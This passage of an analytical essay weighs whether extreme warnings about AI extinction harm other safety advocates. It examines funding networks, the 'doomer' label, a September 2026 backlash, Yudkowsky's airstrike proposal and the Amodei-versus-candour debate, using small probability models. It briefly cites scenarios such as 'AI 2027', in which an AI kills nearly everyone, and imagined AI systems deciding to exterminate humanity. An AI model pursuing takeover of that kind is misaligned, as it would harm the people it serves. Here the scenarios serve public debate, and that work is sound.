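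Careers overlap as well. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit for alignment research, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces many such people to LessWrong, an internet forum that took human-level AI seriously in the 2010s, before most of the world did. Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group at his previous employer. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, was so struck by the overlap that he named it the "REL nexus", for rationalists, effective altruists and long-termists, in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and long-termists give great weight to the distant future.) He observed that these people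 are everywhere both in AI development and among those warning about it.

Some of the public warnings also share funders. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on media projects, according to its application form. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced content creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. A viewer who sees five favourite creators warn about AI in the same month may assume they reached their views independently, even if one or two funders prompted them all.

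A little probability shows why this matters. Suppose an advocate's big claims prove badly wrong with probability p, and the correlation between two advocates' errors is ρ. If a listener finds that one was wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too becomes

p + ρ(1 − p).

Suppose two advocates each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are uncorrelated, the second advocate's chance stays at 20% after the first makes a mistake, and a listener has no reason to hold that mistake against the second. If the correlation is 0.25, because both rely on the same essays and talk to the same friends, the chance rises to 40%. It is then reasonable for the listener to doubt them both, even though the second advocate has said nothing foolish.

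Even if the funders changed no one's mind and only gave money to people who were already worried, the recipients' views would still be correlated. The charge that donors bought these opinions needs much more evidence, and at least one creator's behaviour counts against it. Hank Green, whose science channel ran a paid collaboration with ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

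Anyone who reasons this way also has to count successes, so a critic who mentions the network only when a member is wrong is not making this argument. When one advocate's claim holds up, the chance that the other advocate is wrong falls to p(1 − ρ), which is 15% in the example.

The correlation also depends on what the listener wants to know. A shared funder or forum is good evidence that two people take extinction seriously, but poor evidence that they agree on what to do about it. Anthropic's founders and some of its fiercest critics come from the same community. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI and now warns about it, complained to The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies". A listener therefore has some reason to discount the fifth warning from this network, but hardly any reason to assume that the fifth person supports the first one's demands.

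Critics have extended the funding argument to a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Half of the 2,778 published AI researchers surveyed put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that funders associated with effective altruism had supported the group, and that some researchers suspected this had shaped the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought too many questions were written from what he called an "AI-doomer" point of view. For some questions, respondents had to suppose that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task.

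Dietterich's complaint would be equally valid whoever had funded the survey, because anyone can read the questions and see whether they are slanted. A funder's identity matters more when outsiders can't check the work. This is a problem for an evaluator like METR, whose most valuable findings come from inside companies that give few other people access. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, had no very satisfying answer to the suspicion. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she told the magazine, adding that she did not even know what all her colleagues believed about extinction.

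### Whether to say "doomer"

Most people who worry about AI dislike the word "doomer", and they disagree about whether anyone should use it. Its defenders argue that a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars on a political programme is going to get a name, and that the alternatives are not very good. "AI safety" also covers engineers who think extinction is far-fetched. "AI pessimist" would include the scholars Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are very critical of AI and at least as critical of talk about extinction. Some people who work on AI safety in Berkeley use "doomer" without hostility because they want a short word for a real cluster of views.

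The defenders are right that a distinct group exists. *AI discourse analyzed* draws on 400,000 posts from about 740 influential accounts. It uses AI to summarise each account's views and sorts the accounts into five main groups, with the "High P(doom)ers" separate from "The Pragmatic Safety Establishment". An AI told to find groups will usually find some, but these two are easy to recognise. If "doomer" referred only to the High P(doom)ers, it would be rude but fairly precise.

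The label "doomer" lets a speaker make an accusation without naming or quoting anyone. "Doomers want to bomb data centres" sounds like a factual report, but the same claim about METR would be plainly false, and a listener would ask for the quotation. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay that criticises the movement's strategy, drew a similar complaint from a commenter on LessWrong, who thought that writing about a single doomer movement mostly made it easier for the critic to feel superior. The commenter also doubted that so many different people could ever have had one plan.

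Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections, have applied the word "doomer" to the AI safety community in general, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back these groups, which accuse doomers of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who later launched his own super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already suggested separately that some advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called these suggestions an attempt to intimidate critics.

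### The backlash of September 2026

The attacks intensified sharply after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Three days later, in *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?*, Strom (2026) asked conservative readers who was behind the warnings. By 14 September, in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, Dragu (2026) had asked whether more than a decade of warnings from technology experts had been an excuse for global control. Both headlines treat many people as one campaign with a single hidden purpose. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

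In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to trace the source of the attacks, using AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts on X. Johnston identified dozens of accounts pushing the attacks and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", targeted METR, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time and spiked just after the resignation.

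Much of the activity came from a network of accounts linked to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Johnston names the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the *All-In* podcast, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the advocacy. But some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left.

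The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation spread these attacks widely, but weaker evidence that they coordinated the attacks or account for most of the criticism. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the sample can't show how ordinary users reacted or how many criticised Coxon without calling anyone a doomer. Everything about AI was also getting more attention that month. Johnston cites polling in which the public's interest in the subject rose more in one week than in the previous year, so supportive posts probably spiked too. People with the same interests, including advocates who share a funder, often say the same things without any plan.

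Johnston also has a stake in this, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. The article acknowledges part of this, conceding that well-funded groups are trying hard to spread warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. It also says the charge of running a messaging campaign fits the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets". That is a fair point about hypocrisy, but it does not refute the original charge.

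The attacks on METR are the most informative detail, because METR had not predicted anyone's death that week. Johnston thinks it became a target because Dario Amodei's essay, published shortly after the resignation, proposed giving outside evaluators like METR access to the leading companies. If that is right, METR was attacked because it was useful to a plan for regulation, and a milder tone would not have prevented the attacks. Someone who favours restraint could answer that the attacks found an audience only because Coxon had alarmed people first. The posts are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the resignation and the essay came so close together.

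### Sceptics who see one industry story

Some critics on the left group the same people together because they see the warnings as the industry advertising itself, nearly the opposite of Sacks's view that activists are hobbling it. In the British magazine *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball complained that the public was taking AI researchers' word for the danger. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* discusses Coxon, Evan Hubinger (Coxon's former colleague) and Geoffrey Hinton together, as people repeating a story that the industry has imposed. Ball doesn't consider Hinton an outside witness even though he has left Google, because he thinks Hinton still has the industry's habit of treating the people who build AI as the only ones who understand it.

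In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answers the cruder version of this charge, that companies invent the danger to raise their share prices or get smaller rivals banned. He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also shows that company leaders held these fears before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Coxon and Kokotajlo risked or gave up fortunes by leaving. Finally, Alexander says the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

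This is a convincing answer to the claim that the executives are lying. But the same evidence helps critics who talk about networks, because a transcript of Amodei and Yudkowsky in the same conversation in 2013 shows the kind of connection they are looking for. The survey has a similar weakness because it comes from AI Impacts, whose funding and questions had already drawn criticism, although the survey's funders did not pay respondents to be worried. Ball's argument also mostly still holds, since he thinks the industry's leaders now believe their own myth, and sincere people can still have learned the wrong way to think about a problem from friends.

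Alexander also warns about AI risk himself. He co-wrote "AI 2027", the scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and he has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

Alexander's most prominent opponent this autumn, the psychologist Steven Pinker, shows that a critic can be severe without treating everyone as one group. Pinker turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate for money and replied in writing. In the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) says he will explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He is separating claims here more than people. Someone can accept the work of making AI systems reliable and reject the forecast that they will exterminate us, and the label is then little help in deciding whether to believe a particular test result. The distinction is harder to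 apply to a person like Hubinger, who works on alignment and also fears extinction. Even so, Pinker opens with the killing scene from "AI 2027", its most memorable part.

### One sentence about an airstrike

The most famous case of one person's statement affecting other people's reputations is an essay Yudkowsky published in *TIME* on 29 March 2023. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute had released its open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. Yudkowsky had not signed it, because he thought it asked for too little.

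He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of chips, track every such chip sold, and lower the permitted amount of computing power over time. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

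Critics summarised Yudkowsky's proposal as "bomb the data centres", which leaves out that governments would do the bombing to enforce a treaty. Yudkowsky protested that he had been describing the force behind an international agreement, not calling for private violence. He had a point, since states do back some agreements with a threat of force, and most people who propose a ban would rather not discuss that part. But his proposal did include airstrikes, and readers who were alarmed by its sentence about nuclear war had read it correctly.

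In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described believers in AI risk as people whose demands ranged from a ban on development to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. He also said that professional AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers were paid to be doomers. Andreessen presented Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes as the most extreme demand of a whole movement. He included AI ethicists in that movement, although many of them can't stand Yudkowsky's arguments.

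People who had not endorsed the essay had to respond to it. The day after it appeared, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about its prediction that everyone would die, although her government had not proposed even a six-month pause. Andreessen's version caused a different problem for the letter's signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio. They had called for a pause, imposed by governments if companies refused, but anyone who made that modest request could now expect to hear about airstrikes. Because Andreessen had attributed the demand for airstrikes to a whole category of people, no individual could clear it up by pointing to their own words, and a signatory who denied making it would spend part of the interview on Yudkowsky.

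The harm this did to them is much harder to judge. Two months after the essay, Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Sam Altman all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so the essay's mention of an airstrike had evidently not kept respectable people away from the subject. More people might have signed without it.

### How much restraint can buy

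If opponents were going to group everyone together anyway, advocates gain less by choosing their words carefully. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum involving Levine, one participant argued that commercial interests and a dislike of regulation had always been there, and that AI safety groups had only organised this opposition by seeking influence, not created it. The attacks on METR fit that account fairly well, as does Andreessen's inclusion of the ethicists, who had made no claims about extinction to tone down.

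Restraint by advocates may still protect some of their shared reputation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-funded campaign can persuade 200 out of 1,000 undecided voters to distrust everyone who warns about AI, whatever the advocates say, and another 50 if it can show them a real quotation about airstrikes. Blaming the quotation for all 250 overstates its effect by a factor of five, but dismissing it because the campaign would have happened anyway overlooks the 50 voters it did persuade, who could matter in a close vote.

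Opponents can choose whom to group together, but they have less control over what they can truthfully quote. An accusation backed by a quotation will probably also spread further among journalists and legislative aides, who check for evidence, than the word "doomer" alone. Careful advocates can't keep themselves out of the category by being more careful. The restraint that would help them most has to come from the few people whom opponents most want to quote, and those people often think the danger is so great that holding back would be irresponsible.

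## The case for restraint: extreme claims spend credibility that belongs to everyone

Dario Amodei has made the best-known argument that the loudest people worried about AI have harmed the rest. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. Their language reminded people of religion or science fiction, he says, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks it was already clear that a backlash was inevitable and that the issue would become polarised and therefore gridlocked. By 2025 politicians were mostly interested in AI's opportunities, although he thought the real danger was getting much closer.

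### From sensational claims to gridlock

On this account, sensational claims put off people who might have listened, and some of those people turn against the whole subject. Once their opposition lines up with a party or a cultural identity, agreeing with the other side hurts a politician, and even modest bills stall. The stalled bills would also hurt advocates who never exaggerated anything. If legislators see a bill on incident reporting as a "doomer" bill, careful drafting won't do much to help it pass.

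Amodei objects to certainty and to demands that go beyond the evidence, but not to talking about extinction. In his own essay, he imagines AI systems that decide to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals, or because the systems conclude they are playing a video game. He thinks the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" about incentives for proof that powerful AI will seize control. For now he recommends limited rules and an honest search for evidence that might justify stronger ones or show that the danger is smaller than he fears. He sees "a decent chance" that much more significant action will eventually be warranted.

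Amodei offers little evidence for this chain. He names none of the least sensible voices and cites no poll that moved or bill that failed because of them. The step from backlash to polarisation looks especially weak. In a footnote, he acknowledges that the public seems very concerned about AI risks but that policymakers haven't responded. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that the vast majority of Americans don't want AI to continue on its current path. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the fight as the public and the experts against companies and governments. If that is right, gridlock arrived without a deeply divided public. Politicians may have split anyway, but they had other reasons to take sides.

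The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, takes up Amodei's argument and draws a nearly opposite lesson from it. He says that lawmakers of both parties have asked him questions that repeat exaggerated claims, such as the immediate disappearance of entire jobs, and he wants to move past "doomer-driven reactionary laws". Among the hasty measures he criticises are proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users that they are talking to an AI, sometimes as often as every hour. Amodei thinks alarm leads to gridlock, while Frazier thinks it leads to too many laws. Both could be right, Amodei about Congress and Frazier about the states, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory that alarm leads to bad policy. Frazier's example of exaggeration is also fairly close to Amodei's forecast that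 AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

### Experts who stop listening

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, worried more about losing the people who understand AI best than about losing voters and legislators. During a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, he sketched two deliberately exaggerated futures for AI safety. In the first, the field becomes the place where talented young researchers go to learn about the latest models. When the public eventually demands regulation, plenty of competent people understand the risks and can run the new institutions. In the second, AI safety comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but repels many of the experts it needs, activists overstate the dangers of current models to win support, and the resulting rules are full of loopholes. Ngo wrote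 that people were telling AI researchers they were "worse than Hitler", and that this had happened to a friend of his.

Here the spillover affects recruitment, since Ngo's friend might turn down a job at METR because of an insult that nobody at METR would make. Ngo still thought that campaigning for strong governance could be valuable, but he asked campaigners to consider how it would affect the field's culture. One reply described the opposite scenario, in which technical researchers made too little progress while a movement like environmentalism built broad coalitions and won national legislation. Environmentalists had, after all, helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo conceded that he was appealing to intuition.

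In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo blamed the backlash on the AI safety community being "structurally power-seeking" rather than on its tone. He meant that the community tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and favours people who share its worries when giving out jobs and grants. Outsiders cannot check anyone's motives, so they resist whoever seems to be gathering power. Ngo wants advocates to build legitimacy by informing the public and supporting safeguards against concentrated power, and to give up the idea that it is their job to ensure a good outcome.

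Softer language would do little about this problem. A donor who quietly helps place dozens of people in government offices is seeking power in Ngo's sense, while a protester with a megaphone may be informing the public, as Ngo recommends. Ngo also warns that people easily overestimate the harm of bad publicity, and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity would have.

Ngo has since moved away from restraint. He has left OpenAI and now says that fear of its executives governed many of his actions there. He thinks that people who worry a lot about alienating others easily talk themselves into accommodating them too much. In another discussion, he added that people who can only be reached with a softened message are seldom the ones who can think clearly about AI. These views undercut much of his 2023 argument, but not his point about legitimacy, which never depended on a softer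 message.

Critics of PauseAI on LessWrong focus more directly on what advocates claim. In a discussion of why so few people in AI safety support the group, one commenter said that its web page on risks might look like a list of every bad thing PauseAI could find about AI, and that seeming careless about truth could backfire. Another argued that AI safety has "very limited political capital", and that calling for a pause makes you sound unreasonable and lets people ignore your other opinions. This hurts the person who calls for a pause, but it hurts others only if the listener holds the call against them too.

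The phrase "political capital" suggests that advocates could also lose a shared supply of policymakers' time. An aide may have time for only one AI bill this year, so a doomed request for a pause could use up the time that a smaller request needed, even if the aide thinks no worse of anyone. Someone else in the discussion thought endorsing a pause would do much less harm, provided that advocates admit it isn't politically realistic yet. These are mostly impressions from inside the field, and an example of an official who stopped listening to someone else because of PauseAI would be stronger evidence than any of them.

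### The premises

The argument for restraint rests on three premises:

1. An extreme claim attracts attention, and the speaker keeps most of it.
2. The audience cannot tell the speakers apart, so the loss of trust falls on all of them.
3. Lost trust returns slowly.

The conclusion is that advocates make more extreme claims than would be good for them as a group.

Amodei says that sensational accounts made the least sensible voices the most prominent, which supports the first premise, but he gives no figures. Drew Spartz got ten million views for "murder", which is better evidence. Still, some of the attention reaches other people. Jacob Coxon's resignation got him an interview with Anderson Cooper and probably brought more readers to the essay Amodei published days later.

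Ngo offers an analogy for the second premise. When people objected that the organisations he had called power-seeking were very different from one another, he compared the objectors to an Episcopalian telling an atheist neighbour that Episcopalians aren't meaningfully allied with Baptists. The differences seem large to insiders but much smaller to outsiders.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, groups people even more broadly. Jones dismisses warnings from the safety researchers Coxon and Evan Hubinger partly because of failed predictions by other "Tech Bros", including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to eradicate spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. Jones also says that the public is growing suspicious, but cites no survey. The article is good evidence that at least one listener groups people this way, but restraint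 among AI doomers wouldn't have helped much, because the people who made those predictions were promoting technology. Hubinger's estimate also covers the next ten years, so it can hardly have failed after a month.

Audiences can also fail to judge one person's claims separately. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against smears and says that some of Coxon's statements are true and others speculative, but that the media too rarely distinguish between them. A viewer who rejects Coxon's forecast about the next five years may also reject his account of what his former colleagues believe, which he was in a good position to give. Marcus thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

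The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Ngo wrote in 2024 that "reputational costs do accumulate over time", and Jones still holds a forecast from 2004 against people. But Amodei describes the politics of AI as a pendulum, which suggests opinion can recover fairly quickly. Musk and Sam Altman were backing slower development by September 2026, despite any damage done by the claims of 2023. A defender of restraint could answer that AI's progress forced this change and that trust in the early alarmists never came back. If so, new evidence can make up for lost trust, and the loss matters less than the premise implies.

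The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all three premises are true. The formula for how much care members take under a shared reputation assumes that each member counts only their own share of the benefit. But someone who believes AI may kill everyone wants the whole group to succeed, so they have a reason to count everyone's losses.

Good intentions may not be enough, though. Suppose 50 advocates could each go on television with a claim that would in fact do harm, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

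1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

When any one advocate can make an extreme claim that affects everyone's reputation, the most confident person decides for the whole group. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Advocates who read the same forums will make more similar mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one of them misjudges but doesn't remove the problem. The curse is a better basis for the argument than selfishness because it applies even to people who care only about preventing the disaster. Ngo complains that people in AI safety are good at using the phrase but haven't learned enough from their movement's past mistakes.

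### What else changed in 2025

The policy shift that Amodei wants to explain had several other possible causes, including a change of government. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The platform's stated objection was that the order hindered innovation and imposed radical left-wing ideas, which doesn't sound like a reaction to warnings of extinction. A defender of Amodei's account could reply that the alarm of 2023 helped produce the order. Ngo thinks Musk's changes to Twitter's censorship policies, which had nothing to do with AI risk, were a big reason part of Silicon Valley backed Trump.

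Competition with China gave politicians another reason to go faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model on the day Trump took office, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later Britain, which had a Labour government, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change of party in Washington can't fully explain Britain's decision, unless Britain was simply following the US.

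Amodei also blames money. In the same essay, he says that US policymakers have largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation, and that the simplest measures struggle with "literally trillions of dollars per year" at stake. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, likewise attributes the backlash mainly to organised economic interests. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, and institutions that slow would have fallen behind even if everyone had spoken politely.

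Extreme claims could still have made things worse by giving lobbyists something to quote, but Amodei does not try to estimate how much. The gridlock was also not complete, since California and New York both passed transparency laws for the largest AI developers in 2025, during the supposed backlash.

### Who gets to say what is sensible

Amodei has a stake in where the line between sensible and extreme falls, because a pause would stop much of Anthropic's work. Quartz wrote that his January essay "reads as a positioning statement", and even Frazier, who agrees with most of it, warns that he has "significant skin in the game". When Amodei proposed in September to slow down, Karpf (2026) was willing to accept in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that his concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

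His record partly rebuts this charge. He praised the new state laws, which bind Anthropic but exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Alexander's evidence that company leaders had these fears before they founded their companies also suggests he is sincere. But a sincere person can still be a poor judge of which demands are too extreme, and a transparency law costs Anthropic far less than a pause would.

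In January Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI development "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking companies to slow down. He could fairly reply that the evidence had changed over the summer, as he had said it might. Still, anyone who asked for a slowdown in January would have sounded extreme by his standard, though they were eight months ahead of him.

### Saving credibility for later

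In practice, restraint can mean avoiding embarrassment rather than being accurate. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies like OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that most feedback from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than whether the work was sound, and that this affected which projects people would take on. This is one anonymous account, and the reviewers were protecting a company's name, not the credibility of everyone who warns about AI. Still, advocates who policed one another's claims would probably also be tempted to focus on appearances, because embarrassing statements are easier to notice than errors.

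Defenders of restraint could reply that a true warning is no use if nobody believes it, so advocates should save their credibility until the evidence is strong. Amodei comes close to saying this when he ties stronger measures to clearer signs of imminent danger. Waiting is worthwhile only if those signs come early enough to act on.

Let s be the chance that an extreme demand succeeds now, and w the chance that convincing evidence appears while governments can still act. Let b be the chance that governments would then listen to the people who warn about AI, and suppose that a failed demand now lowers b by d. Making the demand now gives the better overall chance of success if

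s + (1 − s)w(b − d) > wb,

which rearranges to

s > wd/(1 − w(b − d)).

Suppose b is 60% and a failed demand would cut it to 30%. Someone who is 90% sure that convincing evidence will come in time should hold back unless the demand has at least a 37% chance of succeeding now. The threshold falls to 18% if they think the chance of timely evidence is 50%, and to 3% if they think it is 10%. Amodei and Nate Soares could therefore agree about how much an extreme claim damages other advocates and still disagree about whether to make it. But d has to include the damage to every advocate's later chances, so a speaker who considers only their own reputation will set the threshold too low.

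## The case for candour: hedging and disowning others also cost the group

Saving credibility for later makes sense only if keeping quiet does little harm. In the last example, a failed demand cut the chance that governments would listen from 60% to 30%, and someone 90% sure of timely evidence needed a 37% chance of success to justify making the demand now. Years of hedging might also lower the 60%, because officials may never learn how worried the experts are, or may find out later and feel misled. If hedging lowers it to 40%, the required chance of success falls to about 12%. If hedging lowers it to 30%, as a failed demand would, any chance of success justifies making the demand now.

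### The price of being the only one to say it

Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, made this case in the 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, written with a co-author who signed himself Gabe. The two had discussed a halt to AI development with researchers, investors and politicians. Many told them that a halt would be ideal but wasn't feasible, and that asking for one would make people take their feasible requests less seriously. So they would be tactical in public, without lying outright. Leahy and Gabe call this lying because it predictably leaves people with false beliefs. They say it also made their own work harder, because when they called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

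Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They said Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They suspected that many supporters of these policies privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop.

One commenter on the essay thought that talk of extinction would sound much less strange if 50 people from respected institutions openly put the risk above 10%, "instead of just that weird, longstanding kooky-guy, Eliezer Yudkowsky". A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose an audience has a fixed amount of scorn, C, and divides it equally among the k people who make an alarming claim. Someone who joins them pays C/(k + 1). The earlier speakers each used to pay C/k, so together they save

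k(C/k − C/(k + 1)) = C/(k + 1),

which is exactly what the newcomer pays. Speaking up costs the group nothing overall, but the newcomer bears the whole cost and other people get the relief.

If speaking honestly is worth v to each person, they will do it only when v exceeds C/(k + 1). With C = 60 and v = 3, nobody gains by speaking until 20 others have, and after that everybody does. A group of 50 can therefore stay silent even though all of them would be better off if they all spoke. *on lies and liars*, a follow-up to the 2023 essay, argues similarly that people find it hard to admit the danger mainly because nobody's true opinion is common knowledge, and that each researcher who becomes franker makes it easier for the next.

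The model assumes that each person faces less scorn as more people share it. An audience that already despises "doomers" might despise each of 50 people as much as it would despise one, and then there is no tipping point.

Hedging can also hurt people who really aren't very worried. Suppose 50 of 100 experts think the risk is high and 50 think it is low, but half of the worried experts publicly say it is low. A listener who hears "low" can then be only 67% sure that the speaker means it (50 out of 75).

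There is some evidence that people soften their views like this. The same commenter had interviewed people in or near AI policy while evaluating grants, and believed that many argue for regulation by citing AI-designed bioweapons, which they do fear, without mentioning an AI takeover, which they fear more. The commenter considered this normal politics, but thought that misleading someone who asks directly would be "a defection on our collective discourse commons", because it makes it harder for everyone else who holds the same view to tell the truth.

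Another commenter gave the example of Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND think tank. When a senator asked him at a hearing how much risk human-level AI posed, Matheny said he didn't know, that the question was really difficult, and that audits and tracking of computing power would help either way. The commenter was sure that this answer hid Matheny's real beliefs. Someone else thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. An outsider can't easily tell a tactful answer from an uncertain one, which makes it hard to punish people for being tactful.

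The grant evaluator also heard reasons for caution. Established policy staff worried about amateurs who get meetings in Washington, show that they don't understand Congress, and leave aides laughing at their proposal. When a better-prepared group brings a similar proposal six months later, it has to overcome that first impression. This spillover is real, but it comes more from incompetence than from candour. The evaluator had also heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing for admitting to serious worry about superintelligence.

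### Asking for less than the danger seems to require

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that a softened message also makes listeners suspicious. His example in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) is SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to talk openly about extinction and to propose rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived.

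Soares drew the opposite lesson. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Neither man was responding to a warning about extinction. Soares suggests one reason is that people who believed everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so listeners look for another motive. He admits that he and his friend could each fit the evidence to what they already thought. Both politicians might also have said the same about a much stronger bill.

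He found better evidence in the reaction to his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, before it came out. They sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements didn't quite fit their view of what people in Washington would accept, but still wasn't sure that bluntness would have worked in 2023. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public, much as the tipping model would predict.

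Endorsements are a poor sample, because people who dislike a book rarely write a blurb for it. After publication, several reviewers who took the danger seriously were less impressed. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, found the book disappointing. He thought it relied too heavily on an analogy with evolution, assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and treated any misalignment as if it must be catastrophic. These objections are about whether the book is right, and they would be just as strong if no other advocate's reputation were at stake. Scott Alexander, who agreed with more of it, complained that its takeover story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. His complaint is closer to an objection about the book's effect on readers, and only objections of this kind support the case for restraint. The two kinds are hard to separate, though, because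 predicting everyone's death in the title does other advocates more harm if the book's argument fails to support it.

### Disowning the more worried

When Amodei blamed sensational voices for the backlash against AI safety, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that "doomerism" was a slur and that a plain description of what powerful AI would do is bound to sound like science fiction. He wrote that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," and complained that Amodei wrote of "autonomy risks" instead of an AI takeover, which makes the warning easier to ignore for readers who would rather not listen.

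Mowshowitz quotes a related complaint from Harlan Stewart, who thought Amodei had portrayed his critics as crazy while keeping deniability by not saying which ones he meant. Readers can then apply the description to anyone more worried than Amodei, including people who have never said anything quasi-religious. If Amodei had named and quoted someone, that person could have replied, and the description would not have extended to anyone else.

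Disowning others can also benefit the person who does it. Mowshowitz mentions that a summary of the essay got three million views and presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. An advocate who attacks unnamed extremists may therefore get credit for being sensible while harming other people's reputations. Defenders of restraint make the same complaint about sensational claims. Mowshowitz still thinks allies can criticise each other. He calls the 2023 pause letter a mistake and says that some proposed bills would have regulated models that were too small. These criticisms do less harm to other advocates because their targets are clear.

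### Jacob Coxon's resignation

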